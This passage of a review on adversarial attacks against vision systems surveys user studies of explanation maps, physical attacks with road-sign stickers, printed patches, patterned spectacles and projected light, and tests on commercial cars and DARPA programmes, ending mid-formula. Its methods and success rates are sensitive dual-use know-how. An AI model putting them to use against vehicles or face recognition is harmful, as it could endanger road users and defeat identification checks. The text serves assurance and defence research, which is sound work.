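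In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 online participants pictures with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked them to decide whether each label was right. Most participants also saw one kind of explanation. Some of the pictures had been altered by PGD at a budget of 16/255, but nobody told the participants which ones.

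The table shows how often participants rejected a wrong answer. The figures for attacked images are derived from the published averages, assuming a third of the images were attacked.

| Shown besides the confidence score | ImageNet, attacked | Dog breeds, attacked | Dog breeds, ordinary errors | Dog breeds, confident ordinary errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 71% | 68% | 42% | 26% |
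| Grad-CAM map | 70% | 65% | 39% | 20% |
| Map from a masking method | 75% | 59% | 32% | 15% |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72% | 67% | 46% | 28% |
| Three similar training pictures | 75% | 58% | 33% | 19% |

On ImageNet, which mostly shows familiar things, two kinds of explanation helped people reject attacked images. On dog breeds, which few participants knew well, all the explanations made them more likely to accept the wrong answer for an attacked image. Across all the dog pictures, the masking maps and the similar pictures significantly reduced participants' accuracy, while Grad-CAM had no significant effect. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a heat map often covers a large part of the dog without picking out the feature that distinguishes the breed, so it looks reasonable for almost any breed.

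The last column covers errors the classifier made with at least 80% confidence. Attacks can also produce confident errors, so the low rejection rates in that column suggest that operators who lack the expertise to judge the image alone may miss those errors too.

A separate program produced the map of the most prominent object, and the map contained no information about the classifier. People who saw it still caught the most ordinary dog errors, partly because they rejected more answers overall, correct and incorrect alike. Researchers who count only the errors people catch can therefore mistake a general tendency to reject answers for an ability to recognize wrong ones.

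Eleven machine learning researchers did the same task on ImageNet. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68% of the time, and the six who used similar pictures were right 77% of the time. None of them worked without an explanation, so the result does not show whether Grad-CAM helped.

Both teams also compared people's answers with automatic scores of whether a map falls on the object. Nguyen and colleagues found that the scores' correlation with participants' accuracy was at most 0.22, and Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation. The overlap scores used in experiments on attacks may be no better at predicting what a person will notice.

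### Over-reliance

People value explanations even when the explanations do not help them find errors. For a high-risk use such as driving, participants in Kim and colleagues' study would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it was at least 10.9 percentage points more accurate. For a low-risk use, the required difference was 6.2 points.

Müller found several studies in which saliency maps made people agree with the model more often without making them more accurate. In one, maps made people agree more with the model's unconfident predictions and less with its confident ones. In another, maps led medical experts to see disease in normal images. People also tend to miss important features that a map doesn't highlight.

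### Clinicians and a biased model

Most of these participants were laypeople, but Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. They did this first without a model, then for three patients with a standard model and for three with a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations.

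Accuracy without a model was 73.0%. The changes from that baseline, in percentage points, were:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only an estimated 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The trial therefore does not rule out a moderate benefit, but it gives little support to the regulatory guidance that treats explanations as a remedy for model errors.

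Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's account of the trial, describe a model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, yet they failed as a safeguard. It is unclear from the trial whether the clinicians missed the problem or noticed it and followed the model anyway. A highlighted area of bone may also be hard to interpret, since a reader can't tell from it that the model is using age.

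A smaller experiment had a similar result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The experiment measured overall accuracy, so it can't show how often the maps helped the neurosurgeons catch an error. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

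### What an attack needs when a person checks the result

None of these experiments involved an attacker who wanted to deceive the person as well as the model. Vadillo and colleagues worked out what such an attacker would need. They compare the model's answer and explanation with the truth and with what the person would have said. Four combinations are useful to an attacker:

- The answer is right but the explanation is wrong, which might lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.
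- The answer is wrong and the explanation supports it.
- The answer is wrong and the explanation fits neither that answer nor the truth, which people are most likely to notice.
- The answer is wrong but the explanation is the one a person would expect for the true class.

Which of these would work depends on what the person knows and can do:

| Person's position | Example | What the attack must produce |
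| --- | --- | --- |
| Cannot correct the output in time | self-driving car | a wrong answer |
| Has no expertise | malware classification | any of the combinations |
| Has some expertise | complex diagnosis | an explanation consistent with the visible features or the predicted class |
| Knows only part of the subject | recognises a reptile but not its species | an answer and explanation consistent with that part |
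| Has high expertise | picture containing several objects | an ambiguous explanation that suits more than one answer |
| Is checking the model before use | any | an explanation that justifies errors or hides a bias |
| Needs the explanation more than the answer | predictive maintenance | a wrong explanation, even with the right answer |

In medicine, an attacker may find it easy to produce an ambiguous explanation. A doctor would expect the map for almost any skin diagnosis to highlight the lesion, so the maps that Zhang and colleagues' attack preserved can support both the right diagnosis and the wrong one.

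Vadillo and colleagues did not test the scheme on people. It assumes that a highly expert user will notice a wrong answer or explanation unless it is ambiguous. The clinicians' results suggest that this is optimistic, so an approver should not treat a professional qualification as evidence that an operator belongs in the high-expertise row.

### The missing trial

Nguyen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that earlier researchers who had attacked explanation maps had not studied how the attacks affect people who use the maps. There still seems to be no published trial of professional image analysts working with manipulated maps. Schneider and colleagues did test manipulated explanations on people, but only for film reviews.

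Recent work in neighbouring areas shows that such a trial is feasible. *When AI Persuades* (2026) measures people's trust in wrong answers accompanied by explanations designed to persuade. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), clinicians made dosing decisions with randomly shuffled explanations, without knowing they were faulty. Researchers can also recruit relevant professionals. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (2026) reports that a short course made intelligence analysts better at distinguishing generated images from photographs. Before the course, they did about as well as the general public.

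A decisive trial would use the operators, images and time limits of the intended job. It would randomly assign operators to see the prediction alone, the prediction with its map, or the prediction with a map unrelated to the classifier, which would control for general suspicion. Each group would see the same mix of correct predictions, ordinary errors, and errors caused by attacks on either the prediction alone or both the prediction and the map. Errors would have to be about as rare as in real use. In Folke and colleagues' experiment, the classifier was wrong in about two thirds of the trials, which could teach participants to expect mistakes.

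The main results would be the share of wrong predictions that operators override and the share of correct ones that they override. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the first share, the study would need about 350 independent judgements of wrong predictions per group. If each operator judged ten wrong predictions, each group would need at least 35 operators, and more in practice because one person's judgements tend to be alike.

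For approval, the most important comparison is between operators who see manipulated explanation maps and operators who see no maps. If the first group overrode fewer of the classifier's errors, adding the maps would have let an attacker mislead the operator as well as the classifier.

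## Trials with printed, worn and projected patterns

Unlike someone who edits an image file, an attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign controls only the sticker, not the background. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes this and other obstacles. The distance and angle change as a car approaches, and the light and weather vary. Printers do not reproduce every colour, and a camera may not register a very faint change.

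Printing errors can be large enough to obscure a faint perturbation. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled a face recogniser every time by changing the face's pixel values by an average of only 1.7. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9.

### Photographed printouts

In the simplest kind of physical trial, researchers print an attacked picture and photograph it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this with an office printer and a phone, pointing the phone roughly straight at the page in normal indoor light. They made no attempt to help the perturbations survive. For each attack they drew 102 ImageNet pictures at random and measured the accuracy of Inception-v3. These are the results at a budget of 16/255:

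| Attack | Attacked image files | Photographs of attacked printouts | Photographs of unaltered printouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step (FGSM) | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Several steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Several steps towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The attack that worked best on image files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues think that multi-step attacks depend on subtle combinations of exact pixel values, which printing and photography disturb. In simulations, changing brightness and contrast had little effect, but blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80 to 90% of these attacks. Each accuracy figure is based on about 100 pictures, which gives a margin of error of up to ten points, too small to explain the reversal. An approver therefore can't rank physical threats by how well the attacks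 work in digital tests.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a later trial with the same arrangement and a newer phone. Printing destroyed ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations of up to 16/255, and the classifier recognised the photographs correctly. After the researchers adapted the attacks to the printing process, accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases. The two trials gave different results for ordinary FGSM, so the equipment or the model probably matters as well as the attack.

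### Optimising for the average view

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced expectation over transformation, a method that several later trials also use. An ordinary attack looks for the change that works best on one image, whereas this method uses many simulated photographs of the altered object, with different angles, distances, lighting and camera noise. A program runs the classifier on each photograph, adjusts the pattern so that the attack works better on average, then simulates new views and repeats the process.

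Suppose one pattern works from the front and in one of nine other views, while another works in eight of the ten. An attack on a single image taken from the front might produce the first pattern, but averaging over all ten views favours the second.

A wider range of simulated views generally requires a larger change to the object, and the attack is not guaranteed to work from views outside that range. The method defeats some defences that randomly rotate or rescale a picture before classifying it, because the attacker can include those changes in the simulation.

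Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern meant to make Inception-v3 classify it as a rifle, and a baseball with a pattern meant to make it classify the ball as an espresso. They photographed each object 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

| Object | Attacker's chosen class | Another wrong class | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
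| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the other wrong answers were similar to the target class, such as "revolver" for the turtle. If any wrong answer is dangerous, counting only the target class would understate the harm. The gap between the two objects also shows that results for one object are a poor guide to results for another.

*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a single patch that works almost anywhere because it was optimized for its average effect across many scenes as well as views. A classifier labeled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance, and anyone who obtains the pattern can print it.

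This result is a demonstration, and Brown and colleagues measured success rates only for patches inserted digitally, using 400 photographs for each patch size. In those tests an ordinary picture of a toaster was much less effective than the patch, so the patch did more than add another object to the picture. The researchers also tried the printed patch on a phone app whose model they had not used to make it. The patch had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

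### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers, designed to look like street art, on a real stop sign. Their classifier distinguished 17 kinds of US road sign with 91% accuracy. In photographs taken by a stationary camera from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at up to 40 feet (12 metres), it always classified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit. They then filmed the sign with a phone mounted on a car approaching at up to 20 mph, and the classifier gave the same wrong answer in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

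A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, gave the attacker's chosen answer in 80% of the stationary photographs and 87.5% of the frames. Stickers imitating graffiti lettering worked less often, in 10 of 15 stationary photographs.

A car might combine several frames before acting, but a majority vote helps only if most frames are classified correctly. If each frame independently had an 84.8% chance of being classified as the attacker's chosen wrong answer, that answer would win a majority vote over five frames 97% of the time. Real frames are not independent, because neighbouring ones look alike, but this is no reason to expect voting to help.

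The researchers cropped each picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped less precisely, one classifier gave the chosen answer for about 70% of pictures and the other for about 60%, although at least 90% were still misclassified. A car has to find the sign before it can classify it, often with an object detector, a program that locates and labels the objects in a picture. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that Lu and colleagues found the leading detectors of the time unaffected by these stickers, and that Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version did fool detectors. Neither result shows what would happen in a car on sale, where the classifier is only one component.

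### Spectacles, clothing and light

Face recognition is a classification task when the system chooses from a list of known people. In Sharif and colleagues' physical trial, three of the researchers wore spectacles with patterns printed on the frames. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression. The trial used two networks, one that could recognise 10 people and another that could recognise 143.

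When a wearer was only trying to avoid recognition, the frames worked in at least 80% of photographs. One wearer needed larger frames to fool the smaller network, perhaps because he was the only person who wore glasses in its training pictures. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. Across the six combinations of wearer and network, the success rate was 100% in two, about 88% in two and about 16% in two.

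The researchers also set a confidence threshold below which the system would not accept a match. This reduced the success rate of the two weakest impersonations to zero and of the middle two to 48% and 75%, but the strongest two still succeeded every time. A threshold is therefore a useful precaution, but it can fail completely for particular pairs of people, which an average over all six would hide.

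Later researchers tried to make such accessories less noticeable and cover more viewpoints. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes eyeglass frames generated to look real, patterned face masks, and three-dimensional simulations of the whole face.

A patch on clothing also has to work when the fabric folds. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) cites a 2024 patch by Guesmi and colleagues that fools person detectors, looks fairly natural and tolerates creases better. It also cites Wei and colleagues, who found that differences in how cameras process images strongly affect whether a patch works. An operator who replaces a camera therefore can't assume that an earlier trial still applies, even if the classifier is the same.

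An attack that uses projected light leaves no mark on the object. In one trial, researchers projected patterns onto the faces of 50 people to attack two open-source recognition systems and a commercial one. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) reports that all three were vulnerable, with and without access to the model's internals. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) compares this trial with an earlier attack from *Invisible Mask* (2018), in which small lights on a cap gave off infrared light that people nearby could not see. *Invisible Mask* gives a success rate of over 70%, but this is how often the researchers could find a pattern that infrared light could produce, not the share of people who would get past a working camera.

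### An attack on depth

A 2026 trial used stripes and projected light to attack depth estimation rather than classification. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), repeated patterns can make stereo cameras misjudge distance. A vehicle could label the car ahead correctly and still brake because that car seems too close.

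A stereo system has two cameras side by side. It matches each point in one picture with the same point in the other and measures how far the point has shifted. Nearby objects shift more. With regular stripes, several matches look equally good. If the true shift is 20 pixels and the system picks a match at 30, it places the object at two thirds of its real distance.

Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In a driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The tests combined simulations with a real vehicle at a controlled facility. The university's announcement gives no success rates, so the size of the risk is unclear.

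Rampazzi points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. The team therefore changed the conventional algorithm to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and also modified the AI models. An approver cannot use a classifier's high robust accuracy to rule out this fault, so an assurance case has to cover depth estimation separately.

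### Vehicles seen from above

Attacks on overhead cameras are harder because a vehicle may fill only a small part of the picture and its apparent size changes with altitude. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) notes that researchers had tested most attacks on overhead imagery only digitally. An exception, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), describes patches that worked against a car detector, though less reliably as light, weather, season and distance changed. It still calls such attacks a realistic threat.

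Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. The team, mostly from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, tested four versions of a common object detector on 22 drone videos of a Jeep in the Californian desert, filmed mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route, but found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

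The same patches had worked digitally. Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The table compares digital results from this study and from Woo and Lee's:

| Test images | No patch | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hartnett and colleagues, aircraft images | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Hartnett and colleagues, drone images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
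| Woo and Lee, patch on the roof | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

In two of the three rows, a random pattern already caused much of the damage, partly through occlusion. Without this control, a trial would overstate what the adversarial design adds. In the middle row, the detector still found nearly as many of the real vehicles as before, but the patch produced many false detections. The score of 0.02 therefore doesn't show successful concealment.

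Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the patches failed in physical tests because of scale. In one example, digitally shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect, and the printed patches did cause false detections when photographed close up with a phone. The failure is a reason not to rely on digital figures, but it is weaker evidence that overhead detectors are safe, because the researchers optimised only one patch over a range of sizes and describe their tests as not comprehensive.

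Woo and Lee report a successful physical trial, which they credit to an earlier publication. Researchers filmed three cars from about 40 metres above a street and 60 metres above a car park. They measured the detector's average confidence that an object was present, as a fraction of its confidence without a patch. On the street, patches on the roof reduced this fraction to between 0.20 and 0.34, while patches on the ground around the car reduced it to 0.43 and 0.75. In the digital tests, the patches around the car had reduced confidence more. Woo and Lee suggest that a roof patch stays aligned with a moving car, whereas small errors in position weaken a patch on the ground.

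In the car park, the detector's confidence fell to between 0.21 and 0.75 of its normal value. Whether the detector then misses the car depends on the operator's threshold. If its normal confidence is 0.9, a fraction of 0.34 leaves about 0.31, so the detector would miss the car at a threshold of 0.5 but detect it at 0.25. The physical results list no random pattern for comparison, so they cannot separate the effect of the design from the effect of covering the roof.

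The two trials used different detectors, altitudes, patches and measures of success, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Neither shows what would happen at satellite distances.

### Explanation maps in physical trials

None of the trials described here measured an explanation map. Subramanya and colleagues' patches, which fooled a classifier while staying hidden from Grad-CAM, existed only in image files. A printed version would have to control both the prediction and the map as the view changed. This seems harder than controlling the prediction alone, but the added difficulty shouldn't count as protection until someone has tested it.

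Ordinary noise can change an explanation map too, so researchers would also need repeated photographs of the unaltered object under the same conditions. The extra work could be small, since anyone who kept the photographs and the model from an earlier trial could compute the maps now.

### What a controlled trial can show

A successful trial shows that a pattern changed the output of a known model under recorded conditions. One well-run trial is enough to disprove a supplier's claim that ordinary variation in distance, angle and light protects the model. Eykholt and colleagues drew this conclusion from their trials with road signs.

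How far the result extends depends on how many different objects the researchers tested, and a large number of pictures can obscure this:

| Trial | Objects or people | Pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Athalye and colleagues | 2 objects | 200 photographs |
| Sharif and colleagues | 3 people | 30 to 50 photographs per person and attack |
| Hartnett and colleagues | 1 vehicle | 22 videos |
| Woo and Lee | 3 cars | 7,351 frames |

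Thousands of frames of three cars give a precise average for those cars but little evidence about other cars. Most of these attackers also had full access to the model, and the researchers chose the places, cameras and lighting.

Trials of this kind measure the effect of an attack, not how often attacks happen. In the drive-by test, the classifier misread 84.8% of frames after someone had obtained it, designed stickers for it and put them on the sign. The risk in use also depends on how often anyone does all that. Hartnett and colleagues note that an attacker could instead cover a stop sign with a plastic sheet or knock it down. An approver needs evidence about attackers and past incidents to estimate how often attacks will happen, as well as a trial in the intended conditions to estimate what an attack would do.

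## Tests on commercial vehicles and the public record on military systems

A car's software combines the classifier's outputs from many camera frames before it decides whether to show a sign on the dashboard and, in some cars, change the speed. An attack can therefore fool the classifier without affecting the car, but a small classifier error can also lead to a collision. Only tests on complete systems measure these effects, and few researchers have run them.

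### Four cars and thirty attacks

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test on commercial cars, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference. They attacked the sign recognition of four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. An agreement with the manufacturers keeps the cars anonymous, but the paper lists five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry.

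All the attacks were hiding attacks, which use stickers on a real sign to stop the car from detecting it. Wang and colleagues chose three published methods that had already fooled unfamiliar models in physical trials. One was the object-detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, and the others came from Zhao and colleagues in 2019 and Jia and colleagues in 2022. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three. The rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, against the models they were designed for.

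The researchers had no access to the cars' software. They made each pattern on one of two public models and relied on transfer. Some of the cars recognise only one of the two signs tested, so there were five functions to attack, with six patterns for each:

| Car | Stop sign | 25 mph speed limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | 0 of 6 attacks worked | no such function |
| C2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | no such function | 0 of 6 |
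| C4 | no such function | 0 of 6 |

The researchers drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before reaching a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign. Every car displayed the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run, and the other two, both against C2's stop-sign function, worked in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer to other models.

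The published rates also did not predict which attack would work. Jia and colleagues' method had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, and they had fooled a commercial car with it, but it had no effect on any of these four cars. Eykholt and colleagues' method had the lowest rate, 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes. The average of 6.67% does not describe any particular car, and someone who approves C2 has to deal with two attacks that worked on it every time.

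Three runs are too few to rule out an attack that works half the time, since it would fail all three one time in eight. Wang and colleagues explain that more runs would have taken so long that the lighting would have changed. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure is probably too high, because it counts all sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

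### Cars that keep a sign in memory

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 still responded to the missing sign in every run. Unlike C1, these cars kept the sign and its position in memory until they had passed it, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

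This memory makes it harder to hide a sign. The attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because one detection is enough to store it. A false sign benefits from the same design, since the car has to detect it only once. If the approach contains $m$ such moments, and the attacks succeed at moment $j$ with probabilities $h_j$ for hiding and $a_j$ for a false sign, their chances over the whole approach are

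$$H = \prod_{j=1}^{m} h_j, \qquad A = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - a_j)$$

Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign with 90% probability each time hides it all ten times with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. A false sign that the car detects with 10% probability each time appears on the dashboard with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. Averaging over frames would give success rates of 90% for the first attack and 10% for the second.

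But if glare or a bad angle determines the result for the whole approach, all ten moments have the same result and the rates stay near 90% and 10%.

A faster car also has fewer chances to detect a sign. Over the last 30 metres, a car has about 13 seconds at 5 mph and about two at 30 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign, and the attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second, the attack works 24% of the time at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. The slow driving in the car park may therefore have made the cars look safer than they would be on a road.

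Wang and colleagues applied their formulas to physical tests of the same three methods on public models, assuming speeds of 25 to 35 mph:

| Hiding method | Model it was made for, average over frames | Same model, whole approach | Six other models, average over frames | Same six, whole approach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
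| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Against the model it was designed for, Eykholt and colleagues' method hid the sign every time at 25 to 30 metres but only 10% of the time at 5 to 10 metres. The car could detect and store the sign in that one range where the method is weak.

Zhao and colleagues had also designed false signs. On the model the attacks were made for, the frame average suggests that hiding a sign is about three times as successful as showing a false one. Over the whole approach, however, the success rate is 87.6% for false signs and 45.1% for hiding. On other models, the rates are 64.2% and 12.4%.

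Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars. C1 has no such memory, yet it resisted all six attacks, and the one car that the attacks fooled does have it. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor, and their data do not seem to support a stronger claim.

The car tests also leave out the attacks that memory should make easier. The researchers put no false signs in front of the four cars, so the 6.67% figure doesn't measure how often a fake stop sign would make a car brake. They also didn't try to make a car read one sign as another, which is the attack closest to ordinary misclassification. The success of that attack would depend on whether the car replaces an earlier reading with a later one. If it does, an attack on a speed limit sign has to work only in the last moments before the car passes. An approver could ask the manufacturer whether later readings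 replace earlier ones.

### A production car in 2019

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier test that did try to change what a car reads from a sign. The researchers worked in the automotive security unit of Harman International, a maker of car electronics. They printed altered speed limit signs at full size, placed them around a test track in the Negev desert and drove a production car past them at 30 to 70 km/h. They recorded the car's outputs from its internal data network. Like Wang and colleagues, they had designed the signs using their own models, without access to the car's.

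About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those did so on almost every lap. The researchers counted a sign as a success if the car read the speed they had chosen or if the sign recognition system froze for about a minute, a reaction they had not expected and could not explain. They counted it as a failure if the car ignored the sign, although a driver who relies on the display would then miss a real speed limit. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, those cases would have been successes.

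The 40% rate applies only to signs that had passed several rounds of selection. Morgulis and colleagues began with about 1,500 candidates, kept about 100 that reliably fooled a second classifier when shown on a television screen, and then chose the final set by hand. They had expected fewer than 5% of unselected signs to transfer to the car. Wang and colleagues printed one pattern for each combination of method, public model and sign, without such selection. The two rates therefore reflect different amounts of effort by the attacker, as well as different cars and goals. The higher rate is more relevant to an attacker who has time to prepare and needs only one sign that works.

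### Results on recorded data and on the road

Both tests assumed an attacker, but engineers more often check a driving system by adding rain, blur or sensor noise to recorded data. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (July 2026), Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco examined how well such tests predict what a car will do. They applied 72 perturbations to recordings and then, where the computation was fast enough, to the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat driving itself at 20 km/h along a city street with parked cars.

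The car ran two driving systems in turn. One is a neural network that converts camera pictures directly into steering commands. The other uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, to find obstacles, and a separate planner then chooses a path around them. The results on recorded data misjudged both systems in both directions:

| Perturbation | Average effect on recorded data | Result on the road |
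| --- | --- | --- |
| Raindrops on the camera | squared steering error of 0.80 | finished the route at the highest strength |
| High-pass filter on the camera | squared steering error of 0.10 | collision at the highest strength |
| Random thinning of LiDAR points | system kept 74% of its detections | finished the route at the highest strength |
| Impulse noise in LiDAR points | system kept 96% of its detections | failed at all three strengths |

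A recording cannot show how errors build up. When a real car steers slightly wrong, it takes its next image from a slightly different place, and the next error adds to the first. The LiDAR system sometimes stopped detecting parked cars for a few frames. This hardly changed the average detection rate, but Lambertenghi and colleagues think it kept the planner from settling on a path.

For the camera system, the rank correlation between steering error on recorded data and failure on the road was 0.56, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the perturbations in the same order. For the LiDAR system, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40. The five most harmful camera perturbations on recorded data included none of the five most harmful on the road, but this is weaker evidence than the correlations. The researchers made 119 runs on the vehicle, roughly one for each setting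 tested, so many settings tie at a failure rate of 100% and the choice of the top five is partly arbitrary. The correlations are also limited because they come from one car on one street.

The same study suggests that training on perturbed pictures is useful even if testing on them predicts little. The researchers trained the camera network further on perturbed pictures and compared it with the original on a wet road, with mud on the windscreen, in low sun and with real raindrops. The retrained network finished all 12 runs and the original finished one.

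None of these perturbations came from an attacker, but the study undermines a common argument in assurance cases. Error on recorded images only loosely predicted failure under ordinary rain and noise. Robust accuracy is also measured on image files, so it needs separate evidence before it can support a claim about a vehicle.

### Simulators and small robots

A simulator lets researchers inspect the driving software and see where an attack stops working. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on three driving programs from a public competition, using patches placed in a simulated town. Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three.

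Patches designed to steer the vehicle out of its lane failed at first, although they changed the direction the neural network predicted. In one program, a rule compared that direction with the satellite navigation route and overrode the network when the two differed too much. The attack succeeded once the researchers switched the rule off. In another program, the attack failed even with the rule off, probably because of the controller that turns predictions into steering commands.

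A few lines of conventional code protected the car better than the network did, but only against one kind of harm, since no rule stopped the car from braking unnecessarily. An approver should ask which wrong actions the surrounding software can block and test for the others separately. The programs were competition entries, and the researchers made the attacks easier by turning off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches.

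In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested attacks on small wheeled robots. For most of the attacks, they assumed that someone had already broken into the robot's software. Running PGD on the robot disturbed the steering but also cut the frame rate by 68.5%, so an overloaded processor may have caused some of the harm. In the one attack from outside, they projected false lane lines onto the floor, and the robot steered by them.

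### What DARPA has published

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has run two programmes on such attacks. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), ran from about 2020 to 2024 and mainly produced tools for researchers. In December 2021, DARPA announced the public release of several of these, including Armory, a platform for running attacks and defences under the same conditions, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that IBM had started before the programme. The release also included APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. In 2024, the news site DefenseScoop reported that DARPA was passing the results to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

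These tools help a developer find out how a model responds to known attacks, but they do not show how a fielded weapon or vehicle would respond. DARPA's page on the second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (*SABER*), says that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings and that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model.

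SABER is meant to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and have it attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years. The team may combine physical objects, adversarial examples, computer intrusion and electronic warfare, as long as the effect is on the AI. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages the programme, explained this breadth in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* by saying that earlier work had focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

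The plan, which Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, presented to possible contractors, lasts 24 months. Four months of preparation come first, then nine months of exercises with a ground vehicle, nine with a drone, and a short final stage. Each set of exercises contains four experiments. The red team tries to lower the vehicle's average speed or make the drone's mission fail, and its score is

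$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}, \qquad P = \frac{N}{B}$$

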